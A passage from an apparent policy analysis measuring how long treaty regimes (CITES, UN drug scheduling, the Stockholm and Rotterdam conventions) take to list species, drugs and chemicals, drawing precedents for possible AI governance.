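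The study measures the time from evidence to listing, so its figure of a decade can't be compared directly with the Stockholm Convention's 66 months, which run from nomination to binding date. The study also doesn't separate the time before nomination from the time after it, but a rough split is possible. A species that a government nominated at the first opportunity would wait about 26 months on average, while species that CITES listed late waited about 120. The 94-month difference covers two or three conferences at which either no government nominated the species or the parties rejected the proposal. Since parties adopt most proposals, the usual reason was probably that no government had nominated the species.

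The main objection to the study is that it treats the 271 unlisted species as a backlog. *Don't overlook CITES criteria*, a reply by Challender, Hoffmann and colleagues, who included staff of IUCN and the CITES secretariat, raised this objection but did not dispute the waiting times. The Red List measures extinction risk, whereas CITES has separate criteria about biology and trade. A species with some link to trade may not meet them if trade is only a minor threat, so some of the 271 may not have qualified for listing.

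Wilcove and Frank (2019), in *Criteria for CITES species protection*, answered that this was a reason to send Red List species to CITES almost automatically. The parties could still apply their own criteria and refuse, but the refusal would be on record. At present, nobody can easily tell whether governments considered an unlisted species and dropped it or simply overlooked it. Their argument seems right, and the same uncertainty makes the average wait for unlisted species less reliable than the average for listed ones.

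The argument continued for several years. In *Challender et al. (2021) misinterpret the recommendations regarding an IUCN-CITES interface*, Frank and Wilcove (2022) defended the finding of waits of well over a decade. They pointed out that Appendix I covers threatened species that "are or may be affected by trade", so trade need not be the main threat. In *Accurate characterization of wildlife trade and policy instruments*, Challender et al. (2022) replied that tighter regulation is not always the cautious choice, because a listing can undermine conservation, for example by taking away local people's reason to look after a species.

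A later study covered more species but didn't measure how long they waited for protection. Challender, Cremona and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying species likely threatened by international trade on the IUCN Red List*, searched more than 38,000 threatened and near-threatened species and judged that international trade was likely to threaten 2,211 of them. CITES listed 1,307 of these and left out 904 (41%), of which 370 were endangered or critically endangered. The unlisted share was 28% in the 2019 study, but the later search was broader, so the higher figure doesn't mean that CITES had fallen further behind. Challender and colleagues also warned that not all 904 would meet the listing criteria.

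Their description of how species get nominated supports the idea that nomination is the bottleneck. Governments usually propose species that live on their own territory, and nobody works through the threatened species in order of need. Some governments lack the money or expertise to write a proposal, and campaign groups sometimes draft one and then look for a government willing to submit it.

CoP20 added 77 species to the appendices. At that pace, adding the 904 species would take twelve conferences, or about 36 years, even if the parties listed nothing else. The pace can be much faster when one nomination covers a whole family. CoP19, for example, listed all the requiem sharks, a group that featured prominently among the 904.

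### Listing a species between conferences

The treaty gives parties ways to avoid the 18-month wait. A third of them can demand an extraordinary conference at any time, although the 150-day rule still applies. They can also amend Appendices I and II by post.

Any party can start the postal procedure on any day. The secretariat circulates the nomination and its own recommendations, and parties have 60 days to comment. It then circulates the comments. If no party objects within 30 days, the listing becomes binding 90 days later. These periods total 180 days, about six months, plus the time the secretariat takes for its own steps. For marine species, the secretariat also has to consult the international bodies that deal with them.

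A single objection forces a postal vote, which can take another 60 days and bring the total to 240, roughly the same eight months as a conference listing. Unless at least half of the 185 parties (93) reply, the nomination goes to the next CoP. The secret ballot on eels in Samarkand drew 143 votes and abstentions, but the delegates there were already in the room. Objecting is also easier by post. Japan opposed the okapi listing but chose not to block consensus in front of the other delegations, and it might have been less reluctant to send a letter.

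Parties seem to use the postal procedure rarely, though it is unclear how many times they have used it since 1975. Challender, Cremona and colleagues note that most species added since the treaty began were added at CoPs. The British government's record lists four sets of amendments to Appendices I and II between 2013 and 2023, all adopted at CoPs.

Appendix III is faster because it needs no vote. A country sends the secretariat the name of a species it already protects, with a copy of the relevant laws. The secretariat informs the other parties, and the listing takes effect 90 days later. Israel listed the Palestine viper this way. The notification went out on 3 February 2023, and the listing took effect on 4 May. The European Union did the same for a swallowtail butterfly, *Papilio phorbanta*, between 20 February and 21 May. Other parties can enter a reservation at any time.

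Appendix III contained about 200 species in 2020, or four or five for each year since 1975. Countries have added more than this, because some species later move to another appendix. The rate is still low for a procedure that takes three months and needs no other country's agreement, perhaps because the listing achieves less. Only the country that listed the species has to require an export permit. Exports from other countries need only a certificate of origin, which gives smugglers a reason to claim that an animal came from a neighbouring country.

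Countries that want more protection than Appendix III provides have to go back to the conference. The striped hyena was already in Appendix III when Tajikistan and Israel proposed moving it to Appendix I in 2025. A committee in Samarkand rejected the proposal, although 75 votes were in favour and 47 against. The parties then agreed by consensus to put the hyena in Appendix II (RVO, *Overview amendments Appendices and annotations*, 2026).

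## How long does the UN drug control system take to schedule a new drug?

In 2026 the UN drug control system scheduled two new opioids in about ten and a half months and a synthetic cannabinoid in about sixteen and a half, counting from the day the World Health Organization (WHO) told governments that it would review them. That is slower than CITES but four to six times faster than the Stockholm Convention's median. The drugs had already been around for years by the time they were scheduled, one of them for about a decade. Drug makers can respond to a listing by selling a slightly different molecule, much as AI developers can change what they make, so drug scheduling is the closest precedent for a treaty on AI.

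### Two treaties and a yearly vote

Two UN treaties list drugs in graded tables called schedules. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs (1961) covers opioids, cocaine and cannabis. The Convention on Psychotropic Substances (1971) covers most other drugs, including amphetamines, LSD and synthetic cannabinoids. The split owes more to history than to pharmacology. Hallam, Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma (2014), in *Scheduling in the international drug control system*, a briefing for the Transnational Institute, point out that cannabis falls under the 1961 treaty while THC, its main active ingredient, falls under the 1971 one. (A third treaty, from 1988, covers chemicals used to make drugs and has a different procedure.)

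A member state or WHO can start the process by notifying the UN Secretary-General. The review committee for both treaties is WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence. It carries out a full assessment, called a critical review, in any of these cases:

- A member state or the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs asks for one.
- A shorter pre-review at an earlier meeting found grounds for one.
- WHO learns that people are making a drug illegally, or that it seriously endangers public health, and it has no recognised medical use.

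To help WHO choose, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) supplies data from its early warning system, which collects reports of new drugs from around the world, according to UNODC's *Three new psychoactive substances and coca leaf under critical review* (2025).

The committee now meets every October in Geneva. Before the meeting, WHO sends governments a questionnaire about each drug. In July and August 2025, 91 countries answered it, according to CND Blog (2025), an informal record of UN drug meetings. For a listing under the 1961 treaty, the committee asks whether the drug is open to abuse similar to that of drugs already listed and causes similar harm, or whether someone could easily convert it into one of them. The 1971 treaty requires evidence that the drug acts on the nervous system in harmful ways and that its abuse is, or is likely to become, a public health problem.

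WHO sends its recommendations to the Secretary-General, and the Commission votes on them the following March in Vienna. The Commission's 53 member states decide for all the parties. Listing a drug under the 1961 convention takes a simple majority, while listing one under the 1971 convention takes two thirds. The Commission is supposed to accept WHO's medical findings, but it can reject a recommendation for social or administrative reasons.

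The Secretary-General then notifies governments. A listing under the 1961 treaty binds a state as soon as it receives the notice, with no opt-out. A listing under the 1971 treaty becomes binding 180 days after the notice, and in that time a state can declare that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls. The 1961 treaty is quicker because it has no period for objections, but states also have no time to change domestic law before they are bound. For example, WHO recommended listing two opioids in November 2024 and the Commission agreed the following March, but the US order implementing the decision came only in January 2026, according to the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA 2026).

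### The 2026 listings, day by day

Two of the three drugs listed in 2026, N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene (isotonitazepyne) and N-desethyl etonitazene, are nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids. Both are about ten times as potent as fentanyl in laboratory tests, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's notice *International Drug Scheduling; Convention on Psychotropic Substances; Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (2026). The third, MDMB-FUBINACA, is a synthetic cannabinoid that sellers spray onto herbs or put in vaping liquid.

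The day counts below start from 11 July 2025, when WHO (2025) sent governments an agenda naming all three.

| Date | Step | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July 2025 | WHO names the drugs for review | 0 |
| 22 October 2025 | The Expert Committee's three-day meeting ends | 103 |
| 27 November 2025 | WHO sends its recommendations to the Secretary-General | 139 |
| 12 March 2026 | UNODC announces the Commission's decisions | 244 |
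| 29 May 2026 | The Secretary-General notifies governments, and the nitazene listings become binding | 322 |
| 25 November 2026 | The MDMB-FUBINACA listing becomes binding | 502 |

The last two dates come from UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026). The nitazenes took seven months from the end of the committee's meeting, and MDMB-FUBINACA took thirteen. The notice went out 78 days after the announcement of the vote, compared with a median of 207 days after a COP under the Stockholm Convention.

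The true date of nomination is hard to establish because no government nominated these drugs. WHO wrote in its agenda only that it had received information about them. It must have chosen them some time before it wrote the letter from which the lags are counted, so 322 and 502 days are minimums. Counting instead from WHO's later letter of 27 November, the first formal proposal to list the drugs, would give lags of 183 and 363 days but leave out the expert review.

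A request from a government can take much longer. In 2023 a member state asked WHO to review the listing of coca leaf. In October 2025, 22 to 33 months later, the committee recommended no change. Coca is not a typical case, because the request challenged a decades-old listing of a plant that Andean peoples chew and drink as tea.

The committee and the Commission each meet once a year, so the average wait for the next round is six months, by the same reasoning as for CITES. Adding the 10.6 months that the nitazenes took gives:

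average time from evidence to binding date = 12/2 + 10.6 = 16.6 months

The calculated average for a drug under the 1971 treaty is 22.5 months, compared with 26 months under CITES. The drug system's procedure takes longer, but it is quicker from start to finish because its decision-making meeting is held every year. However, the 22.5-month figure assumes that WHO selects a drug at the first opportunity, which it did not do for any of these three drugs.

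### Years on the market before review

The table gives the time from each drug's first report to its binding date. The sources give only the year of the first report, so each figure is a range.

| Drug | First report | Binding date | Years from first report | Months from selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonitazepyne | 2023 | 29 May 2026 | 2.4–3.4 | 10.6 |
| N-desethyl etonitazene | 2021 | 29 May 2026 | 4.4–5.4 | 10.6 |
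| MDMB-FUBINACA | 2015 | 25 November 2026 | 10.9–11.9 | 16.5 |

The listings took about three, five and eleven years. (An earlier notice, UNODC's *World Health Organization recommends three NPS for scheduling* (2026), dates the first report of isotonitazepyne to 2024, which would shorten its time by a year.) Most of that time passed before WHO selected the drugs. For MDMB-FUBINACA, the treaty procedure took only about an eighth of the total.

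Only some of those eleven years should be counted as delay. A first report means that a laboratory identified the drug, perhaps in a single packet. MDMB-FUBINACA stayed fairly rare for years. Only four countries reported it in 2023, but seventeen did in 2024, after someone worked out a simpler, one-step way to make it. WHO selected it the following summer. The system took two to three years, measured from the surge.

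The system can react within about two years of a first report. Isotonitazene, a close relative of isotonitazepyne, was first reported to the European Union's early warning system in 2019, according to *New psychoactive substances*, a history of that system (Evans-Brown, Gallegos and colleagues, 2022). WHO had recommended listing it by February 2021, according to FDA's *International Drug Scheduling; Convention on Psychotropic Substances; Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (2021), and the Commission agreed to list it that spring. Mephedrone, a stimulant that became popular in Britain as a "legal high", took about seven years. The European system recorded it in 2008, and the Commission listed it in 2015.

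Published estimates of the delay are rough. According to CND Blog's *CND Intersessional* (2024), a speaker at a UN meeting that year said that the standard process takes, at best, several months to a year from the identification of a drug to the vote. The 2026 cases fit this estimate only if "identification" means selection for review, which came eight months before the vote. Even isotonitazepyne took more than two years to get from the first report to a vote.

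### New drugs and scheduled drugs

New psychoactive substances are drugs outside the treaties that people use for their effects on the mind, and many imitate listed drugs. UNODC's count of them rose from 254 in 2013 to more than 1,400 by December 2025. CND Blog's *Reconvened 68th Session CND* (2025) reports that a UNODC official told delegates the Commission had scheduled 89 of them over the same period. That is an average of about 95 new drugs and seven or eight listings a year. By March 2026 the count had reached 1,444, according to UNODC's *Three NPS placed under international control* (2026). Including the three it listed that month, the Commission had scheduled about 6% of them.

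Many new drugs disappear within a short time, so the other 94% are not a backlog. Ramaekers, Bade and Hall (2026), in *How can we facilitate research on the risks and potential benefits*, argue that most of them therefore need neither legislation nor much study. Europe is similarly selective. Between 1997 and 2021, the EU's early warning system recorded 884 new drugs. The EU's drugs agency formally assessed 37 of them, and the EU controlled 27. The UN later listed 26 of those 27, so the two systems agree closely on which drugs to control.

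Still, the committee can review only a few drugs a year, partly because of limited money. It took up four substances in October 2025, including coca leaf, and had seven on its agenda for October 2026. According to WOLA, a research and advocacy group, a shortage of WHO funds cut the number of meeting days in 2025. Hallam and colleagues describe an earlier six-year period when the committee did not meet. If the number of dangerous new drugs doubled, WHO would have to find more money or postpone more reviews to the following year.

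The number of new drugs appearing in Europe each year fell from a peak of 101 in 2014 to 52 in 2021, according to Evans-Brown and colleagues, and to 26 in 2023, according to the EU agency's 2024 report, as quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Growth in New/Novel Psychoactive Substances*. UNODC attributes a slowdown partly to scheduling. That may be right, but China banned whole families of these drugs over the same years, and it is hard to separate the two effects.

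### Replacement by close relatives

The drugs listed in 2026 were variants of drugs already on the list. Isotonitazepyne closely resembles N-pyrrolidino protonitazene, which the Commission had scheduled a year earlier. N-desethyl etonitazene is etonitazene, a long-listed opioid, with one small group of atoms removed. By December 2025, governments had reported 34 nitazenes, and the Commission had scheduled ten in five years. The two added in 2026 brought that number to twelve and left 22 unlisted.

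UNODC's *New psychoactive substances (NPS)*, written when the count had just passed 250, says that another drug replaces each one as soon as a government schedules it. It also says that use of a drug generally falls soon after governments control it, as happened with mephedrone in Britain and Australia. A listing may therefore work well against the listed drug but do little about the total.

The best recent evidence on this comes from new drugs found in the bodies of people who died in England, Wales and Northern Ireland between 2007 and 2022. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (2026) compares the number of times each drug was detected with the dates of British, Chinese and UN controls. Britain had usually banned the drugs first, but detections tended to fall only after China, where many of them were made, banned them too. The clearest case is synthetic cannabinoids, which China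 banned as broad chemical families in May 2021. British detections fell from 112 that year to 14 in 2022.

China's ban covered variants that nobody had made yet, so a small change to a molecule was no longer enough to escape it. Most UN listings name a single drug. This suggests that the wording of a listing can matter more than its speed. However, the ban also applied in the country the drugs came from, and the study can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the location.

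The study is also limited because it compares dates without a statistical test. Detections of some drugs declined before China acted, and four fentanyl-like opioids kept turning up for years after China controlled them in 2015. The steep drop in new stimulants after China's 2015 controls also overlapped with a British law of May 2016 that banned the sale of nearly all new psychoactive substances.

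Users can also switch to a different kind of drug. Cocaine rose from 59% of stimulant detections in 2014 to 86% in 2022, and the researchers suspect people went back to it when the newer stimulants became scarce. World cocaine production reached a record in 2023, so cheaper supply could explain some of the rise. Nitazenes became widespread in Britain in 2023, and the researchers link this partly to restrictions on fentanyl-like drugs and partly to a shortage of Afghan heroin.

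Britain and China then banned nitazenes as a family in 2025. UNODC's *Five new psychoactive substances and two medicines under review* (2026) lists two "orphines", opioids from a different chemical family, among the drugs on the WHO committee's agenda for October 2026. An American laboratory identified one of them, cychlorphine, in mid-2024, before either ban, so its makers could have been responding to the bans only by anticipating them.

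### Provisional control and mephedrone

Both treaties have a faster route, which lets states apply provisional controls to a drug while WHO is still reviewing it. Under the 1961 treaty the Commission can make these controls mandatory, but under the 1971 treaty each state decides whether to apply them.

According to Hallam and colleagues, nobody used these provisions until 2014, when the UK invoked them for mephedrone, citing widespread illegal use and the success of its own ban. The request probably made little practical difference, because the EU had already controlled mephedrone in December 2010, the 1971 treaty let other states ignore the request, and the full listing followed in 2015. At best, provisional control arrived about a year before the full listing, when Europe had already known about the drug for six years.

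Hallam and colleagues objected that provisional control bypasses the health review by restricting a drug before WHO's expert committee has examined it. They saw the 2014 request as part of a "regulatory panic" about new drugs. Their best example is ketamine. Some governments wanted it listed because people take it recreationally, but it is often the only anaesthetic available in poor countries, and 70 of the 74 countries that answered a WHO questionnaire used it medically. The committee advised against listing it in 2006 and again in 2012. Provisional control could have made surgery harder to obtain before the committee gave that advice.

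This objection is strong for medicines but much weaker for nitazenes, which have no known medical use and can kill in tiny amounts. At the 2024 meeting, the speaker who gave the estimate of several months to a year called international scheduling reactive and proposed using provisional control for emerging synthetic drugs. A US representative similarly argued that temporary measures let governments act while they wait for the science.

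Acting early can also improve the final decision. *Scheduling of Newly Emerging Drugs* (Coulson and Caulkins, 2012) examines decisions on 63 drugs that had emerged since 1971. Coulson and Caulkins found that temporary bans that delayed the final decision by 12 to 18 months sometimes allowed it to be based on much more research. They also judged that the United States, which often acted first, had made at most seven questionable decisions.

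Ramaekers and colleagues worry more about how a ban affects research. Strict schedules make it harder to get licences, pure samples and ethical approval, so scientists may never gather the evidence that would justify loosening the controls. They argue that drugs are therefore easier to move into strict schedules than out of them. Cannabis, for example, stayed in the strictest schedule of the 1961 treaty for 59 years, until the Commission voted in 2020 to move it, by only 27 votes to 25. They propose a provisional schedule that restricts sales but allows licensed research. This seems the best answer to both concerns, because the benefit that Coulson and Caulkins found depends on researchers being able to study the drug during the ban.

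### Temporary bans in the United States, Britain and the EU

National governments have faster procedures. In the United States, DEA can place a drug in the strictest schedule 30 days after announcing that it intends to. For example, on 24 June 2026, DEA (2026) gave notice for the opioid O-desmethyltramadol and said an order could follow from 24 July.

The 30 days are a minimum, and DEA can take much longer. On 4 April 2023, it announced that it intended to ban a group of synthetic cannabinoids (Federal Register, 2023). It issued the order 252 days later, on 12 December, and the order took effect the same day (DEA, 2026). That is one day longer than a CITES listing normally takes from nomination to binding date. DEA extended the order in December 2025, two years after issuing it.

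British ministers have been able to issue temporary drug bans since November 2011. An order takes effect as soon as ministers make it and lasts for up to a year, but it expires after 40 days unless Parliament approves it. Each order has to name particular drugs or families of drugs, and new drugs appeared too quickly for the orders to keep up. The 2016 law instead bans the supply of any psychoactive substance it does not exempt, so the government no longer has to list a drug before acting against its sellers.

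The EU sped up its procedure in 2018, according to the EU drugs agency's *Interactive timeline. 25 years of the EU Early Warning System*. Under the new rules, the agency has five weeks for a first report on a drug and six weeks for a full risk assessment, and member states have six months to change their laws, half the previous limit. Mephedrone took about two years under the old rules, from 2008 to December 2010. Isotonitazene went from first notification in 2019 to EU control in 2020.

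All three drugs the UN listed in 2026 were already illegal in the United States, so the listings changed nothing there. They matter more in countries that wait for the UN. India, a growing producer of new drugs, has controlled specific ones only at the same time as the UN or later, according to *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*. A slow listing can therefore leave a drug legal to produce in one country long after others have banned it.

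Cychlorphine shows that a national ban can take effect many months before an international one, and that both processes can start long after a drug appears. By early 2026 it had contributed to at least 55 deaths in the United States, according to FDA's *International Drug Scheduling; Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs; Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (2026). DEA gave notice of a temporary ban on 1 July 2026, two years after the drug was first identified, and could issue the order 30 days later. WHO put cychlorphine on its agenda on 9 July. If WHO's committee recommended listing it under the 1961 treaty in October, and the remaining steps take as long as they did for the nitazenes, the listing will become binding around 27 May 2027, almost three years after the drug was first identified.

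## What does the nomination-to-binding lag leave out?

The nomination-to-binding lag leaves out most of the time between the first warning of a harm and any reduction in that harm. For PCBs, DDT and mercury, more than fifty years passed between the first scientific warning and global action. Some nominations never become binding, so they have no lag to measure, and exemptions can keep a listed chemical in use for a decade or more after its listing becomes binding. The lag can also make control look slower than it is, because some manufacturers stop selling a chemical years before its listing takes effect.

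### From the first warning to global action

The early delay, from the first scientific publication to global action, was 13 years for the ozone layer and 55 to 58 years for PCBs, DDT and mercury, according to UN figures cited in a review of time lags by Hocherman and colleagues. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) published the underlying dates in its *Global Sustainable Development Report 2015*. Staff of the UN Environment Programme helped compile them, largely from case histories by the European Environment Agency.

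For each problem, the compilers looked for when scientists first warned of it and when they were confident about the cause. They then looked for the first effective action by a country, by a region and by the world. The total in the table is the time from the first warning to the global action.

| Problem | First warning | Confidence about the cause | First national action | Global action | Total (years) |
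|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | 1974 | 1976 | 1978 | 1987 | 13 |
| PCBs | 1937 | 1969 | 1972 | 1995 | 58 |
| DDT | 1949 | 1962 | 1970 | 2004 | 55 |
| Mercury | 1957 | 1968 | 2004 | 2013 | 56 |

Except for PCBs, most of the delay came after scientists were confident about the cause. For mercury, that took 11 years and global action took another 45. (The 2004 entry for mercury refers to the UK's Food Standards Agency. It looks late for the first national action anywhere, but it doesn't affect the total.)

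The totals are less precise than they look, because "global action" means different things in different rows. For ozone and mercury it means the signing of a treaty, for PCBs a declaration, and for DDT a treaty's entry into force. If both the PCB and DDT counts end in 2001, when governments adopted the Stockholm Convention, the totals become 64 years for PCBs and 52 for DDT.

The choice of first warning can matter even more. UN DESA starts its account of climate change in 1897, with Svante Arrhenius's estimate of how much warming carbon dioxide would cause. The Kyoto Protocol came in 1997, a century after that estimate but only ten years after the 1987 warning that starts the timeline in UN DESA's endnotes.

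The cases are also unrepresentative. The European Environment Agency collected them under the title *Late lessons from early warnings*, so they are mostly warnings that proved right and that governments were slow to act on, and they exclude warnings that came to nothing.

These totals can't simply be added to the Stockholm Convention's median of 66 months, because for most of those decades governments had no suitable treaty and had to negotiate one. PFOA, one of the fluorinated chemicals known as PFAS, gives a better idea of the wait before a nomination. According to Hocherman and colleagues, manufacturers found evidence in the late 1960s and early 1970s that PFAS harmed people and animals, but the public did not learn of it. The European Union nominated PFOA in 2015, more than forty years later. The Stockholm Convention had been in force for only the last eleven of those years, but that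 is still twice as long as PFOA then took to go from nomination to binding date. AI developers are in a similar position to those manufacturers, since they can test a model before any outsider has seen it.

Visible damage seems to shorten the wait. In 1985 researchers reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica, and governments signed the ozone treaty two years later. France quickly banned the suspected paint on small boats after its oyster beds collapsed in 1982, although the evidence was far from certain.

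### Chrysotile asbestos and the consensus rule

A nomination can satisfy the experts and still stall. The nomination of chrysotile, or white asbestos, has been stalled for about twenty years under the Rotterdam Convention, even though listing wouldn't ban it. Importing countries declare whether they will accept a listed chemical, and exporting countries must make their companies comply with those decisions. But the parties can add a chemical only by consensus, and they can't vote if they fail to agree.

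Experts first recommended chrysotile for the list in 2002, according to UN DESA, and the COP agreed in 2006 that it met the criteria. On 7 May 2025 many parties supported the listing and six opposed it, so the COP moved it to the agenda of its next meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025). That meeting is in 2027. The parties have thus been unable to agree on the form of asbestos that matters most to trade. Other forms have been on the list since 2004, but they made up only about 10% of the total.

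Chlorpyrifos, an insecticide considered at the same joint conference, shows how much the decision rule matters. On 4 May 2025 the parties to the Stockholm Convention agreed to eliminate it. Four days later, after Russia objected, the parties to the Rotterdam Convention gave up trying to add it to their much weaker list. The Stockholm Convention allows a vote as a last resort, which makes it harder for one government to block a listing. It also lets governments bargain over exemptions, so a reluctant government can get something in return for agreeing.

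Some governments argue that a Rotterdam listing has effects beyond its text, because private certification schemes for farm produce treat it as a reason to ban a pesticide, which hurts exporters. Observers at the 2025 COP replied that the main schemes already classed the disputed chemicals as hazardous. If so, the listings would add little to exporters' costs.

Attempts to get round the consensus rule have failed so far. In 2023 some parties proposed a new annex for blocked chemicals that would apply only to countries that ratified it, but the proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority it needed. A blocked nomination can still succeed eventually. The COP accepted in 2015 that a concentrated form of the insecticide fenthion met the criteria, and listed it in 2025.

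### The brominated dioxins

Switzerland's proposal to list the brominated dioxins and furans, a group of toxic by-products, under the Stockholm Convention has stalled. The review committee decided at its 20th meeting, in 2024, that the chemicals met the screening criteria, according to the UK government's *Further background information* (2026). A year later, members could not agree on the risk profile. They asked for more evidence linking the chemicals' long-range transport to harm to human health, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025).

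Because of the deferral, the parties can list the group in 2029 at the earliest, according to *Experts defer decision on new dioxins* (2025), a press release from the joint secretariat of the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm Conventions. The press release dates the Swiss proposal to 2020, but 2024 seems more likely because the committee normally screens a chemical in the year it is nominated. A chemical nominated in June 2024 could have reached the COP of April 2027 and become binding around December 2028, 54 months after nomination. Adoption in 2029 would move the binding date to about December 2030, 78 months after nomination.

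The revised risk profile was on the committee's agenda for 21 to 25 September 2026. A second deferral at that meeting would not by itself change the earliest date. The committee could accept the profile in autumn 2027, evaluate the possible controls in autumn 2028 and still be in time for the 2029 COP.

The delay probably does less harm than it would for a pesticide. These chemicals form unintentionally, mainly when people burn or recycle plastics that contain brominated flame retardants. Countries already have to limit the closely related chlorinated dioxins, which come from similar sources, and the BRS Conventions secretariat points out that the same measures reduce both.

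### How unfinished cases change the average

Counting unfinished cases hardly changes the Stockholm Convention's mean lag, which is 67.5 months for its 25 listings since 2009. If the brominated dioxins become binding in December 2030, 78 months after their nomination in June 2024, the mean rises to 67.9 months.

The average will also be slow to reflect any new delay. No chemicals will be ready for the 2027 COP, so it will be the first since 2009 to list none, according to IISD. After chlorpyrifos and the two other listings that become binding in December 2026, no new cases will enter the calculation for about four years, however long the pending ones take.

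Under the Rotterdam Convention, unfinished cases matter much more. The COP listed seven chemicals at its four meetings from 2019 to 2025 and left eight others waiting. It is too early to calculate a median wait for all 15 because more than half are still unlisted.

Three of these chemicals show the effect on the mean. Fenthion was listed ten years after the COP accepted that it met the criteria. By 2025, chrysotile was still unlisted 19 years after its own acceptance, and acetochlor, a weedkiller, was still unlisted after six.

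- Counting only the finished case gives a mean of 10 years.
- Counting all three gives (10 + 19 + 6) / 3 = 11.7 years.

The second figure is still too low, and it grows by eight months for every year that both remain blocked.

A rule change could hide such cases altogether. In 2025 Kazakhstan proposed letting the Rotterdam COP drop an item it had not settled after three ordinary meetings, but the proposal was withdrawn. The change would have taken chrysotile off the agenda and made the treaty look faster without adding anything to its control list.

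### Exemptions, opt-in states and national law

Some use of a chemical can continue after its listing becomes binding, because the Stockholm Convention's parties often attach exemptions for particular uses. These can last much longer than the listing took. The listing of PFOA became binding in December 2020, but South Korea may use it in certain firefighting foams until 2 June 2030, 15 years after the nomination. The exemption was due to end in June 2026, and the parties extended it by four years at South Korea's request. For MCCPs, which governments nominated in 2021, an exemption for paints and coatings on ammunition runs until 2041.

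Governments tend to add exemptions at the COP. The review committee had already considered which uses of chlorpyrifos to exempt, but governments requested more at the 2025 meeting. The final list covers particular combinations of crop and pest, as well as locusts, leaf-cutting ants, cattle ticks, and wood-boring insects and termites in building foundations. Some delegates objected that late requests avoid scientific review. Others answered that they had no proven alternative and had to protect their food supply. That may be true of many of the uses, but the committee can't check claims made after it has finished its review.

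The parties can also loosen a listing afterwards. In 2025 they exempted some aircraft sealants and adhesives from the listing of UV-328, the first time they had reopened a listing to add an exemption. DDT has been on the restricted list since the treaty began, and the 2025 COP concluded that a few places still need it against malaria.

The binding date doesn't apply to some states. Canada, China and India are among the parties to the Stockholm Convention that have reserved the right to ratify each new listing individually. The treaty sets no deadline for this ratification, so a listing can be in force for most of the world while a major producer of the chemical remains free to make it.

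National law adds another delay. HBCD became binding on most parties in November 2014, but Canada's regulations on it came into force in 2016, eight years after the nomination. Governments also have to plan how they will carry out the treaty and update those plans as the list grows. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, up to 95% of parties submitted a first plan, but fewer have submitted updates. Several parties told the COP that they struggle to keep up with regular additions to the list, especially chemicals found in many products.

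### Flame retardants in gull eggs

Even full compliance may take years to reduce a chemical's levels in the environment. In *Effect of Stockholm Convention Listing on Temporal Trends of Halogenated Flame Retardants*, Vanderlip, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested whether flame retardants in Canadian wildlife decline once the treaty lists them. They measured the chemicals in the eggs of herring gulls, which are useful for this because they feed high in the food chain and, while breeding, mostly find food within a few kilometres of the nest.

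The researchers used eggs collected from 17 colonies between 2008 and 2023. In each sampling year they took one egg from each of 10 to 15 nests per colony, pooled the contents, and measured four types of flame retardant: HBCD, decaBDE, Dechlorane Plus, and the chemicals in commercial pentaBDE and octaBDE. This gave 68 combinations of colony and chemical. For each one, they used a statistical model to look for a year in which the trend changed.

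| Pattern in the eggs | Combinations |
|---|---|
| No significant trend | 51 |
| Steady decline | 9 |
| Decline that began after nomination or listing | 3 |
| Decline that began before nomination | 1 |
| Steady increase | 1 |
| Decline followed by an increase | 3 |

Only three of the 68 showed the predicted downturn in concentrations after a nomination or listing. One came three years after the nomination of HBCD. The other two came six and ten years after the 2009 listing of pentaBDE and octaBDE. With 68 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about three significant results, so these three are weak evidence for the prediction.

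However, the study could easily have missed a real effect, because concentrations varied a lot from year to year and one colony had only six years of data. The sampling dates also suit only two of the four types, HBCD and decaBDE, which were listed in 2013 and 2017. Sampling started just a year before the parties listed pentaBDE and octaBDE, and it ended in the year they listed Dechlorane Plus.

Vanderlip and colleagues think that national rules probably matter more than the date of a listing, though they note that the two are hard to separate because countries use national rules to carry out the treaty. They also describe several reasons why levels might stay high after production stops:

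- Old furniture, electronics and other products keep releasing flame retardants, both in use and in landfill.
- Soil and sediment store the chemicals and can release them later. Dredging in the Detroit River, for example, raised levels of another listed pollutant in Lake Erie's gulls and trout for five to ten years.
- DecaBDE slowly breaks down into the chemicals found in pentaBDE and octaBDE, so a stock of one can replenish the others.

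Such stocks also make delay more harmful, because they grow as long as emissions continue. For mercury, Hocherman and colleagues cite an estimate that each five-year delay in cutting emissions reduces the policy's benefit by 14%.

### Action before a listing becomes binding

The lag can also overstate the delay. The main US manufacturers finished phasing out their decaBDE exports to Canada in 2013, the year decaBDE was nominated. The parties listed it in 2017, and the listing became binding in December 2018. A Canadian buyer therefore lost those suppliers about five years before the treaty required anything.

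It is less clear that the nomination contributed much to this. Vanderlip and colleagues argue that a nomination warns industry of likely restrictions and leads to a gradual phase-out. But the US companies completed their phase-out in the year of the nomination, so they had probably begun it earlier. They also suggest that the prospect of a listing may explain why Dechlorane Plus declined at three colonies although Canada had not banned it, but the dates don't fit this explanation well. At one colony the decline began around 2014, five years before the nomination, and at the other two the levels had been falling since the start of the study.

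There is better evidence that firms and national regulators act on the science or on domestic pressure long before treaty controls take effect. The American company 3M announced around 2000 that it would stop making PFOS, and PFOS levels in two seabird species on Canada's Pacific coast started to fall at about that time. Governments nominated PFOS only in 2005, and its listing became binding in 2010. PCBs in Great Lakes gulls dropped quickly after North American restrictions in 1974, thirty years before the Stockholm Convention took effect.

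Advance notice could also have the opposite effect. A company that expects a ban in five years has a reason to sell as much as it can before then, and an AI developer that expects a limit on training has a reason to finish its largest training runs first.

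## How fast has a treaty list ever moved, and what does speed cost?

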